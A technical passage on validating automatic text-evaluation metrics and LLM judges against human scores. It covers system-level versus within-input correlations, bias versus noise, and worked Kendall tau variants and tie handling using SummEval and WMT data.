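On SummEval's relevance scores, Deutsch and colleagues (2021) found Pearson correlations for ROUGE-1 of about 0.6 at system level and 0.3 within inputs. The model predicts a higher correlation at system level, but if noise were the only problem, a correlation of 0.3 on single outputs would rise to at least 0.95 on averages of 100. That prediction is too high if part of the 0.3 comes from differences between individual outputs, and the 0.6 is imprecise because it is based on 16 systems. Even so, the shortfall suggests bias as well as noise.

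Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated bias from variance more directly. They drew 10,000 random samples of the scored outputs and noted how the metric and the human judges ordered each pair of systems. They counted a pair as bias if the metric's usual order was the opposite of the judges' usual order, and counted changes in the metric's order from sample to sample as variance. On SummEval, ROUGE-4 ordered 29.6% of pairs differently from the experts, and bias alone accounted for 29.4 percentage points, so scoring more summaries would hardly have reduced the error. In translation, BERTScore's error was lower, at 10.2%, but 8.6 points of that were also bias.

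Bias has to be found and corrected at its source. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used regression to remove the effect of length from the verdicts of a language-model judge that preferred long answers. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Noise in the human scores averages out in the same way. Owczarzak and colleagues studied the assessors in NIST's summarisation campaigns, where teams could enter two versions of a summariser. The two versions sometimes produced identical summaries, which the same assessor scored separately, usually with other summaries in between. Any difference between the scores came from the assessor's inconsistency. In 2011, alpha between the two scores for overall responsiveness ranged from 0.49 for the least consistent assessor to 0.93 for the most consistent.

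Owczarzak and colleagues then removed the topics scored by the least consistent assessor, and afterwards those scored by the two least consistent. The ranking of summarisers hardly changed; the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.94. The table shows how this affected ROUGE-2's correlation with the human scores.

| Human score | Level | All assessors | Without the worst | Without the worst two |
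|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | System | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Pyramid | Individual summaries | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| Responsiveness | System | 0.930 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Responsiveness | Individual summaries | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.721 |

Inconsistent assessors lowered agreement on individual summaries but did little harm at system level. At that level, removing them sometimes did more harm than good because it discarded data. Having one assessor score every system's summaries for a topic also helped, as in the translation study by Freitag and colleagues. These results apply only to random inconsistency. If all the assessors had shared a preference for long summaries, averaging would have preserved it, just as it preserves a metric's bias.

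The same pattern appears with current language-model judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges choose the better of two chatbot answers in 4,000 comparisons that a user had already voted on. The answers came from nine systems. Han and Kim measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

| Judge | Single comparisons (kappa) | System-level tau-b |
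|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Kappa is low for every judge, partly because one user's vote is a noisy measure of quality. Averaging over many comparisons helped some judges far more than others. On 23 pairs of systems, users preferred one system in at least 60% of comparisons. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reliably recovered the users' preference on 22 of these pairs with only 25 comparisons per pair. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with 100 comparisons per pair. More verdicts from the same judge do not help when its errors are systematic. For example, users ranked the older model Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. The users may be wrong about this, since they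 voted for what they liked. But a developer who wants to predict users' preferences would do better to change the judge than to collect more of its verdicts.

### Matching the level to the use

A developer choosing between two summarisers compares averages over many outputs, so system-level correlation is the relevant test. A metric that is unreliable on single outputs can still be useful for this comparison. It can even do better than a small human evaluation, because its averages vary less from sample to sample. Wei and Jia estimate that, in their translation data, BERTScore picked the better of two systems as often as human raters did with 600 ratings per system. They assume the human ratings are unbiased, which is doubtful because some came from crowd workers.

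Other uses depend on individual outputs, and each calls for its own grouping:

- **Filtering** means discarding a system's worst outputs. The metric has to compare one system's outputs for different inputs, so the within-system correlation is the closest test.
- **Reranking** means generating several outputs for one input and keeping the one with the highest score. The within-input correlation is closer to this.
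- **A training reward** is a score that a model learns to increase. Training typically makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that score higher than others for the same input, so the within-input correlation is again the closer test.

Metrics often come with evidence for only one of these levels. According to Oliva and colleagues' survey, the papers that introduced BLEU and ROUGE tested them only at system level, while the paper on Prometheus, a language model trained to act as a judge, tested it only on individual outputs.

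Steen and Markert show that system-level agreement can be a poor guide to a metric's other uses. They built an artificial metric that gives every SummEval summary the average human coherence score of the system that wrote it. This metric ranks the systems perfectly but cannot distinguish between two summaries by the same system. The table compares it with two real metrics and with the SummEval expert who agreed least with the other experts. BARTScore rates a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it, given the article. The shuffle classifier is trained to tell intact texts from copies with their sentences in random order. All figures are Kendall tau-b.

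| Scores | System-level | Within input | Pooled | Within system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's average human score | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Shuffle classifier | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Least typical expert | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

BARTScore's correlation falls from 0.72 between systems to 0.17 within them, so it would be a poor filter for a single system's summaries. The expert still reaches 0.75 within systems, so the task is not hopeless, although the experts had seen one another's scores. The classifier is more promising for filtering because it does better than BARTScore at the other three levels. It does worse at system level, but with 17 systems, the difference between 0.62 and 0.72 is well within the margin of error.

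A low segment-level correlation also does not show whether a metric errs mainly in one direction. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) compared ROUGE with human judgements of answers to open questions and found a correlation of 0.31 on individual answers. ROUGE gave low scores to bad answers, but it often gave low scores to good ones too. A developer who used it to discard low-scoring answers would lose many good ones.

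For reranking, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the practical cost of validating at the wrong level. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the answer with the highest score won. Landesberg compared the quality of the winners, according to reference scores supplied with the data, with what random choice and perfect choice would have achieved:

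recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice).

The pooled Pearson correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but recovery was only 21%. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, because most of the variation lay between prompts (74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores). GPT-5's scores largely matched the reference scores on which prompts had received poor answers overall, which raises the pooled correlation but does not help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also gave many candidates equal scores, which left the choice between them to chance.

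In reranking, all the candidates usually come from one system, but neither SummEval nor Landesberg's main dataset reproduces this condition. SummEval has one summary per system for each article, so its within-input correlation compares different systems. Some of that correlation comes from scoring better systems higher, which is why Steen and Markert's artificial metric scores 0.44. A proper test of a metric for reranking would need people to judge several outputs from the same system for each input.

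There is even less evidence on training. Landesberg argues that differences between answers to the same prompt also drive training, but did not train a model. A correlation on a fixed set of outputs also cannot show what happens once the model changes in response to the metric. The model may start to produce outputs that the metric overrates and that were rare or absent in the validation data.

Inferring system-level agreement from agreement on individual outputs is no safer than the reverse. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics on the outputs of four speech translation systems. It measured system-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently each pair of systems can be separated using human scores and using metric scores. The two metrics below are COMETKiwi, a model trained to predict human scores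 of translations, and Qwen2.5 Omni, a general language model prompted to give a score. Both used written transcripts of the speech.

| Translation | Metric | Within-input tau-b | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | COMETKiwi | 0.328 | 86.3% |
| | Qwen2.5 Omni | 0.332 | 95.6% |
| English to Chinese | COMETKiwi | 0.364 | 89.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 Omni | 0.475 | 32.6% |

For Chinese, the language model was clearly better at ranking translations of the same segment but far worse at ranking the systems. Four systems make only six pairs, so one misplaced system can change the system-level figure a great deal. Still, a developer who chose the metric by its segment-level result could have deployed the wrong system.

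Larger comparisons also show that the best judge depends on the level of evaluation. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) used the same human judgements to rank language-model judges twice, once by their agreement on individual comparisons and once by how well they ranked systems. The two rankings differed substantially. System-level rankings of the judges agreed closely even when they were based on different systems and inputs.

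Some studies nevertheless validate a judge on individual outputs and then use it to rank systems. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* used GPT-4.1-mini to rate passages that 20 language models had written to fill gaps in stories. Two people rated 300 of the passages, and their scores had average Spearman correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with the judge's. The study then compares the models by the judge's average scores and reports that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, beat LLaMA-3.3-70B by 4.02 to 3.71. A judge bias of 0.3 points towards the small model's style could account for nearly the whole gap and would hardly affect the correlation on individual passages. Checking for such a bias would require average human scores for each model, but the 300 passages provide only about 15 per model.

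## Computing Kendall tau-b on system scores

Kendall tau-b compares the systems' average scores in pairs, so N systems give N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for six systems and 136 for 17.

*A new measure of rank correlation* (Kendall, 1938) proposed the original coefficient as easy to calculate, with a natural interpretation. It is the number of pairs ranked alike minus the number ranked oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, which gave 0.33 for the invented systems A, B and C. This definition assumes that no two systems have equal scores. *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (Kendall, 1945) compared two ways of handling ties that Woodbury and Student had worked out for Spearman's correlation. Woodbury's method, applied to Kendall's coefficient, gives what is now called tau-a, and Student's gives tau-b.

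### Five kinds of pair

Once ties are possible, every pair of systems falls into one of five groups.

| Kind of pair | Number of such pairs |
|---|---|
| Concordant: humans and metric score the same system higher | C |
| Discordant: humans score one system higher, the metric the other | D |
| Tied for the humans only | Tₕ |
| Tied for the metric only | Tₘ |
| Tied for both | Tₕₘ |

Tau-a, tau-b and a related coefficient called gamma, after Goodman and Kruskal, all start from C − D. They differ only in the divisor:

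tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ) × (C + D + Tₘ))

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau-a, tau-b and gamma have the same numerator but different divisors. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, and gamma divides by the number of pairs tied in neither the metric scores nor the expert scores. Tau-b's divisor lies between these two, so tau-a is always the closest to zero and gamma the furthest from it. Without ties, all three are equal.

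The table shows the calculation for six of the systems in SummEval, using the average expert fluency ratings and ROUGE-1 scores that Fabbri and colleagues report. LEAD-3 is the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, and NEUSUM also copies whole sentences. The other four generate their own wording. The last two columns compare each system only with those below it, so each pair counts once.

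| System | Fluency | ROUGE-1 | Concordant with | Discordant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 | 4.94 | 0.3994 | Pointer Generator | T5, NEUSUM, BART, Bottom-Up |
| T5 | 4.93 | 0.4479 | NEUSUM, BART, Pointer Generator, Bottom-Up | – |
| NEUSUM | 4.90 | 0.4130 | Pointer Generator, Bottom-Up | – |
| BART | 4.90 | 0.4416 | Pointer Generator, Bottom-Up | – |
| Pointer Generator | 4.79 | 0.3921 | – | Bottom-Up |
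| Bottom-Up | 4.42 | 0.4124 | – | – |

There are nine concordant pairs and five discordant ones. The remaining pair, NEUSUM and BART, is tied for the humans but not for the metric. The three coefficients are therefore

tau-a = (9 − 5) / 15 = 0.267

tau-b = (9 − 5) / √(15 × 14) = 0.276

gamma = (9 − 5) / 14 = 0.286

The one tie among the 15 pairs barely affects tau-b, but one unusual system, LEAD-3, has a much larger effect. It is involved in four of the five discordant pairs because the experts found its copied sentences the most fluent, while it ranks fifth of six by ROUGE-1. Without LEAD-3, tau-b would be 0.74.

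### Why there are two factors under the root

The factor C + D + Tₕ counts the pairs that the metric separates, since the pairs in Tₕ are tied only in the human ranking. Likewise, C + D + Tₘ counts the pairs that the humans separate. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that the formula has a factor for each ranking because each has its own number of pairs on which agreement could be expected.

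Tau-b is the geometric mean of two fractions, C − D over the number of pairs the metric separates and C − D over the number the humans separate (with a minus sign if D is larger than C). In the example above, the metric separates all 15 pairs and the humans separate 14, so the fractions are 4/15 = 0.267 and 4/14 = 0.286.

The difference is large when a metric is coarse. Suppose that humans rank 17 systems without ties, while the metric only sorts them, correctly, into a top eight and a bottom nine. It orders 8 × 9 = 72 pairs correctly and ties the other 64. Gamma is 1, although the metric leaves nearly half the pairs tied. Tau-a is 72/136, or 0.53. Tau-b is the geometric mean of 72/72 and 72/136, or 0.73.

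A pair tied on both sides appears in neither factor, so tau-b ignores it completely. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a small example with such a pair. Read as scores for five systems, its two lists are 12, 2, 1, 12, 2 for the metric and 1, 4, 7, 1, 0 for the humans. The first and fourth systems are tied on both lists, and the second and fifth are tied for the metric only. Two of the other eight pairs are concordant and six are discordant, so

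tau-b = (2 − 6) / √(8 × 9) = −0.47.

Tau-a would be −0.40, because it counts all ten pairs, and gamma would be −0.50.

Tau-b can reach 1 only if the metric ties exactly the pairs that the humans tie. If the metric or the humans give every system the same score, one factor in tau-b's denominator is zero and tau-b is undefined. Urbano and Marrero point out that tau-a would be 0 in that case, the same as for random guessing.

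### Measuring accuracy or agreement

According to Urbano and Marrero, Kendall meant tau-a and tau-b for different situations. Tau-a measures an observer's accuracy when a true ranking exists and has no ties. An observer who ties two objects has missed a real difference, so the pair stays in the divisor. Tau-b measures the agreement between two observers when nobody knows the true ranking. A tie by one observer removes the pair from that observer's factor in the divisor, because there is no judgement to agree or disagree with.

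Woodbury justified the tau-a treatment of ties on the grounds that it gives the average result of breaking them at random. In the six-system example, placing BART above NEUSUM would add a concordant pair and give 5/15, or 0.33. The opposite order would add a discordant pair and give 3/15, or 0.20. The average of the two is 0.267, which equals tau-a.

Tau-b assumes that both rankings contain error, which is closer to the facts than treating the human scores as the truth. SummEval's fluency ranking, for example, would probably change a little with three other experts or another 100 articles. Developers validating a metric often do treat the human scores as the truth, which is an argument for tau-a, because a metric that ties two systems is of no use for choosing between them, whatever the reason for the tie. For metrics with continuous scores, the choice between tau-a and tau-b makes almost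 no difference at system level, because two averages are rarely equal. For a coarse metric like the one above, a researcher should report the number of ties along with the coefficient.

### A Pearson correlation of signs

Tau-b is also an ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated on pairs of systems rather than individual systems. For systems i and j, let a be +1 if the metric scores i higher, −1 if it scores j higher, and 0 if they are tied. Let b be the same for the human scores. Tau-b is the correlation between a and b across all pairs, with each pair counted in both directions (i against j and j against i).

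Listing both directions makes each column average zero, because every +1 has a matching −1. Pearson's formula then reduces to

sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²).

The product a × b is +1 for a concordant pair, −1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any tie. Each pair is counted in both directions, so the numerator, the sum of a × b, is 2(C − D). The square of a is 1 when the metric gives the two systems different scores, so the sum of a² is 2(C + D + Tₕ). Similarly, the sum of b² is 2(C + D + Tₘ). Dividing the numerator by the square root of the product of these two sums cancels the twos and gives tau-b.

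The six systems produce 30 rows. Eighteen products are +1, ten are −1 and two are 0, so the numerator is 8. The metric scores have no ties and the human scores have one, so the sums of squares are 30 and 28, and 8/√(30 × 28) is again 0.276. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, presents the coefficient similarly but codes the two directions of a pair as 1 and 0. Without ties, the result is identical because rescaling a column does not change a Pearson correlation.

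This explains why tau-b always lies between −1 and 1. It also links tau-b to the other two common coefficients. If the researcher replaces the signs with the actual differences between scores, the same calculation gives the Pearson correlation of the system averages, which is 0.25 for these six systems. Using differences between ranks instead gives Spearman's correlation, which is 0.29. Both values are close to tau-b in this example.

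### Which tau SummEval reports

SummEval's main results table gives system-level correlations with the expert scores for 24 metrics and metric variants, and for ten simple statistics such as summary length. Each reference-based metric used 11 references per article, the original and ten written by crowd workers. The caption gives the coefficient only as "Kendall's tau", but readers can tell from the values which version it is.

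With 17 systems and no ties, tau is (C − D)/136. The difference C − D must be even, because C and D add up to 136. Every coherence, consistency and relevance value in the table fits this pattern. ROUGE-1's coherence value of 0.2500, for example, is 34/136, and ROUGE-2's 0.1618 is 22/136. With 16 systems there would be 120 pairs, and a tau of 0.1618 would require C − D to be about 19.4, which is not a whole number.

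The fluency values do not fit a divisor of 136. ROUGE-1 has 0.5240, and 0.5240 × 136 is 71.26, which is not a whole number. But if the human averages contain one tied pair and the metric's contain none, the divisor of tau-b is √(136 × 135), or about 135.5, and 0.5240 × 135.5 is 71.0. All 34 fluency values are odd whole numbers divided by 135.5. They have to be odd because C and D now add up to 135. With C − D = 71 and C + D = 135, ROUGE-1 ordered 103 pairs as the experts did and 32 the other way round.

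| Coefficient | ROUGE-1 on fluency, with one human tie |
|---|---|
| Tau-a: 71/136 | 0.5221 |
| Tau-b: 71/√(136 × 135) | 0.5240 |
| Gamma: 71/135 | 0.5259 |
| SummEval's printed value | 0.5240 |

Tau-c, another variant for tied data, would give 0.5241. That result alone is too close to show which variant was used, but for METEOR, tau-b gives the printed 0.6126, while tau-c would give 0.6127.

The conclusion that SummEval used tau-b is an inference from this arithmetic. Fabbri and colleagues changed neither the caption nor the values between the February 2021 preprint and the April 2021 journal version. SciPy's Kendall function returns tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c. It has no option for tau-a, because both variants reduce to tau-a when there are no ties. A recent paper that used SciPy and reports "Kendall's tau" therefore most likely reports tau-b.

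*Summarization Repository* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the documentation for the released data, lists 16 models instead of 17, probably because the two versions of Pegasus share one model code. Recomputing the correlations with 16 systems gives 120 pairs, so the results will probably not match the printed values exactly.

The printed ROUGE scores do not reproduce the published correlations either. Fifteen of the 17 systems appear in both the expert-rating and metric-score tables. For these 15, the printed numbers give a tau-b of only 0.26 between ROUGE-1 and fluency, half the value in the correlation table. The two missing systems may account for part of the gap. The number of references may also contribute, since the paper does not say whether the printed ROUGE scores used all 11. A study should therefore publish the exact system averages used to compute its correlations.

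### Rounding and false ties

The correlations show that SummEval's expert averages contain only one tie, on fluency, but rounding to two decimals creates three more in the printed scores. On fluency, NEUSUM and BART are both printed as 4.90, and Pointer Generator and one version of Pegasus as 4.79. LEAD-3 ties with the other version of Pegasus on coherence, at 4.16, and with NEUSUM on consistency, at 4.98.

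This is about what one would expect. Each average is the sum of 300 ratings divided by 300, so it moves in steps of 0.0033. Totals of 1,469, 1,470 and 1,471 all give averages that round to 4.90. If those totals are about equally likely, two systems that both show 4.90 have roughly a one-in-three chance of being truly tied.

Rounding the averages before computing tau-b can create false ties, which introduce a small error. If rounding created a second tie on fluency, ROUGE-1's correlation would change from 0.524 to 0.519 if the lost pair had been concordant, or to 0.533 if it had been discordant. The effect is larger with fewer systems. In the six-system example, the tie between NEUSUM and BART may be false, and if so, the correct value is either 0.33 or 0.20 instead of 0.276.

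The software can also miss a real tie. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so two systems with the same total rating can end up with averages that differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and the software will treat them as different. SummEval's correlations therefore show only which systems the software treated as tied. Comparing the total ratings, which are whole numbers, avoids the problem when every system has the same number of ratings.

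A real tie in the human scores slightly lowers the highest tau-b that a metric without ties can achieve. With 17 systems and one human tie, a metric that orders the other 135 pairs correctly has a tau-b of 135/√(136 × 135), or 0.996. With six systems and one human tie, the maximum is 0.966. These values are below 1 because the metric separates two systems that the experts rated equally, so a value just below 1 does not necessarily mean that the metric misranked any pair.

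### From tau to misranked pairs

If there are no ties, C and D together make up all the pairs, and the share of pairs that the metric orders wrongly is

misranked share = (1 − tau) / 2.

A tau of 0 means that half the pairs are misranked, 0.5 means a quarter, and 0.9 means one in twenty. Urbano and Marrero describe the same idea as an experiment in which you pick two objects at random and check whether the two rankings agree on their order. The probability that they agree is (1 + tau)/2. The number of misranked pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would turn the metric's ranking into the human one.

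With a few ties, the formula is still a good approximation. For ROUGE-1 on fluency it gives 23.8%, and the true share is 32 of the 135 pairs that the experts separate, or 23.7%. The formula fails with many ties. It gives 14% for the coarse metric that sorted systems into two groups, although that metric ordered no pair wrongly. Penn State's course notes page *Kendall Tau-b Correlation Coefficient* describes tau-b as an estimate of the probability of concordance minus the probability of discordance. When there are ties, that description fits tau-a, because tau-b has a smaller divisor.

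The number of system pairs limits how finely tau can distinguish metrics. With 17 systems and no ties, there are 136 pairs, so correcting one misranked pair raises tau by 2/136, or about 0.015. SummEval reports tau to four decimals, but on consistency, ROUGE-2 (0.5882) ranks only four more pairs correctly than ROUGE-1 (0.5294).

### How the metrics did on each quality dimension

The next table summarises SummEval's correlations. Brackets show the number of misranked pairs, out of 135 for fluency and 136 for the other dimensions. The best metric for coherence and relevance was chrF, a translation metric that counts the character sequences an output shares with a reference.

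| Dimension | Mean tau-b of 24 metrics | ROUGE-1 | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.14 | 0.25 (51) | chrF, 0.40 (41) |
| Relevance | 0.28 | 0.41 (40) | chrF, 0.59 (28) |
| Fluency | 0.37 | 0.52 (32) | METEOR, 0.61 (26) |
| Consistency | 0.39 | 0.53 (32) | ROUGE-3, 0.71 (20) |

The means depend on which metrics SummEval included, and ten of the 24 are versions of ROUGE or of a closely related metric that also matches similar words. Still, coherence was the weakest dimension for 19 of the 24 metrics. A mean of 0.14 corresponds to ordering 57% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

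Fabbri and colleagues explain the coherence result by what the metrics measure. Most match words or short sequences with a reference, so they take little account of how one sentence leads to the next. This is convincing, because unreliable human scores cannot explain much of the metrics' weakness. Even Steen and Markert's least typical expert reached 0.91 on coherence, while the best metric reached 0.40.

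They suggest that relevance is subjective and that consistent ratings of it are hard to collect. That would lower agreement on single summaries, but it is a weaker explanation at system level, where averaging removes most random disagreement. The metrics may instead be poor at judging which content matters.

The high correlations with consistency surprised Fabbri and colleagues, since matching words with a reference does not check facts. They suggest that most of these systems copied heavily from the article, which would make long shared word sequences a good sign of accuracy. Other results in the paper support this. The four systems that copy whole sentences have the four highest consistency scores, and five metrics that tended to score such systems highest, including METEOR and chrF, correlate with consistency at 0.50 or above. If copying is the reason, the result may not hold for systems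 that paraphrase more.

They also suggest that close agreement between the experts helped the correlations with consistency and fluency. But much of the correlation with consistency could come from separating the ten nearly level systems at the top from the seven weaker ones. A metric that separated these two groups but ordered the systems within each at random would get 70 pairs right and half of the other 66, for an expected tau of 70/136, or 0.51. Only 11 of the 24 metrics did better.

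The correlations for consistency also vary widely around their mean. Five metrics, including BLEU and two of the three versions of BERTScore, had correlations between −0.19 and 0.07. BERTScore's precision matches each word of the summary to a word in the reference, and its recall matches each word of the reference to a word in the summary. Recall had a correlation of 0.66 with 23 misranked pairs, precision had −0.19 with 81, and the F-score, which combines them, had 0.04. If a paper reports a correlation for "BERTScore" without naming the version, the result could therefore be anything from one of the best of the 24 metrics on consistency to the joint worst.

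ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest word sequence shared by the summary and reference, allowing gaps, did worse than ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-4 on all four dimensions. On consistency it misranked 58 pairs, against 20 for ROUGE-3. Fabbri and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on the TAC data, which also favoured less commonly reported versions of ROUGE that count longer word sequences. However, they had used ROUGE-L to choose which version of a model to study when a paper had released several.

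These figures all describe systems from 2017 to 2019. A few of those systems were clearly poor on fluency and consistency, and the metrics could order many pairs correctly on these dimensions just by scoring those few below the rest. The same metrics might do much worse on a set of current models with no clearly poor systems.

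## Ties in the scores of individual outputs

Ties are rare between system averages but common between individual outputs. In SummEval, a system's average is taken over 300 expert ratings on a 1-to-5 scale and can have 1,201 values. A single summary has only three such ratings, so its average can have 13, as Gao and colleagues point out.

When most outputs are good, their scores cluster at the top of the scale. If a system's average consistency is 4.90 out of 5, the three experts' ratings of its 100 summaries total 30 points below the maximum, so at least 70 summaries got a 5 from all three. Two such systems must tie on at least 40 of the 100 articles. Ten of SummEval's 17 systems average 4.90 or higher, yet no two of the 17 have exactly the same average for consistency.

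Translation has the same problem. Under MQM, the error-marking protocol, a translation scores 0 if the annotator finds no errors, and current systems produce many such translations. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports how often scores tied in WMT's 2022 data. Humans gave equal scores to 42% to 53% of pairs of translations, depending on the language pair. Regression metrics, models trained to predict a human score, output long decimals and tied at most about 1% of pairs. A GPT-4 judge used a small set of round numbers and tied 47% to 70%. A statistic for individual outputs has to treat both kinds of metric fairly.

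### Two metrics with the same tau-b

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with six translations of one input. If the numbers are error scores, the first four translations are perfect.

| Scores | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Metric 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Metric 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The six translations form 15 pairs. Metric 1 gives all four perfect translations the same score, and its only mistake is to swap the last two translations. Metric 2 correctly orders every pair that the humans scored differently, but it also gives different scores to the four perfect translations.

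| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant (C) | 8 | 9 |
| Discordant (D) | 1 | 0 |
| Tied for the humans only (Tₕ) | 0 | 6 |
| Tied for the metric only (Tₘ) | 0 | 0 |
| Tied for both (Tₕₘ) | 6 | 0 |
| Tau-b | 7/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 | 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77 |
| Accuracy with ties | 14/15 = 0.93 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Tau-b barely separates the two metrics because it ignores pairs tied in both the expert and the metric scores. Metric 1's six correct ties therefore do not raise its score, and its one swap lowers it by two-ninths of the maximum. Metric 2's six false distinctions enlarge only one of the two factors in the divisor, from 9 to 15, and the square root reduces the effect, so its penalty happens to be almost equal to Metric 1's.

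The last row shows the alternative that Deutsch and colleagues propose. It counts a pair as correct if the metric orders it as the humans do, or if both tie it:

accuracy with ties = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ).

Which metric is better depends on the use. A developer who wants the best of the six translations gets a perfect one from either metric. A publisher who wants to know which translations need no editing is much better off with metric 1, because metric 2 gives three of the four perfect translations a worse score than the other perfect one.

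### Inputs without a value

Tau-b is undefined when either the metric or the experts give every item the same score, which is far more likely among the few outputs for a single input than among system averages. Studies commonly drop such inputs and average tau-b over the rest.

Dropping inputs whose outputs all received the same human score affects every metric, but it removes evidence. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect, a metric is neither rewarded for scoring them equally nor penalized for scoring them far apart.

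Dropping inputs that the metric tied is worse, because each metric is then tested on its own set of inputs. Deutsch and colleagues show that one can exploit this by sorting a metric's scores into coarse buckets. In the invented example below, humans rank four outputs for each of three inputs without ties. Rounding the metric's scores to one decimal place keeps those for inputs 1 and 2 distinct and in the same order, but turns all four scores for input 3 into 0.7.

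| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b, original scores | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tau-b, rounded scores | 1.00 | 0.33 | undefined | 0.67 |
| Accuracy with ties, original scores | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy with ties, rounded scores | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Rounding doubles the metric's mean tau-b, even though it only discards information. The gain is likely to occur in practice too, because a metric that gives several outputs nearly the same score is probably poor at identifying the best one. If undefined values are set to 0, the mean after rounding is 0.44, still above the original 0.33. Accuracy with ties is always defined, and here it correctly falls after rounding.

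A study that reports within-input tau-b should therefore state how many inputs it dropped for each metric. That number could be large for a metric like Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, which gave many candidate answers equal scores.

### How WMT has counted ties

WMT's organisers have changed their treatment of ties several times. In the early campaigns, annotators ranked up to five translations of a sentence, and the organisers derived pairwise comparisons from each ranking. They ignored pairs that the annotator had tied, and few metrics at the time produced ties. The table gives the formulas and the results for the two example metrics.

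| WMT editions | Formula | A tie by the metric alone | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ) | Counts as an error | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | Does not count | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ) | Enlarges the divisor | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2021–2022 | Tau-b | Enlarges one factor of the divisor | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The first three formulas all give metric 2 a perfect score because they leave out the pairs it got wrong. These formulas differ only for metrics that tie pairs the humans separate. If humans separate ten pairs and a metric orders six correctly and two wrongly and ties the other two, the 2010 formula gives 0.20, the 2013 formula 0.50, the 2014 formula 0.40 and tau-b 0.45.

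The formulas also give developers different incentives. The 2010 version penalizes a tie as much as a reversed pair, so a developer can raise the score by breaking ties at random, which gets half of them right on average. The 2013 version has no penalty for ties, so a metric gains by tying every pair it would probably get wrong. The 2014 version is neutral between tying and guessing, because breaking the two ties at random would give seven correct pairs and three wrong ones on average, which is again 0.40. It still ignores human ties, which made up about half the pairs by 2022.

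### Tau-c on SummEval

The divisor of tau-c depends on the number of distinct scores instead of the number of ties:

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n² × (k − 1)/k).

Here n is the number of outputs, and k is the number of distinct human scores or distinct metric scores, whichever is smaller. In the example n is 6 and k is 3, so the divisor is 24. Metric 1 gets 14/24, or 0.58, and metric 2 gets 18/24, or 0.75. Deutsch and colleagues print the formula without the 2, so their values are half these. A metric that reproduced the human scores exactly would also get only 0.75, because tau-c can reach 1 only if the outputs are spread evenly over the available scores.

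SummEval's scores are spread very unevenly, which makes tau-c hard to interpret on that dataset. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) reports tau-c and Spearman correlations with the expert scores of individual summaries. The paper's metric, ESTIME, looks for words in a summary that differ from the word the article uses in the most similar context. Its Spearman correlation with consistency was 0.39, almost the same as the 0.38 between BERTScore's F-score and relevance, but the corresponding tau-c values were 0.19 and 0.28.

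This is probably because experts tied far more pairs on consistency. Across all 1,700 summaries, with 13 possible scores, tau-c is about 1.08 times tau-a, which divides by the total number of pairs, including ties. If the experts tied 60% of the pairs, even a perfect metric could reach a tau-c of only 0.43. A tau-c for consistency therefore cannot be compared with a tau-c for relevance, or with a tau-b for either.

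### Calibrating the threshold for a tie

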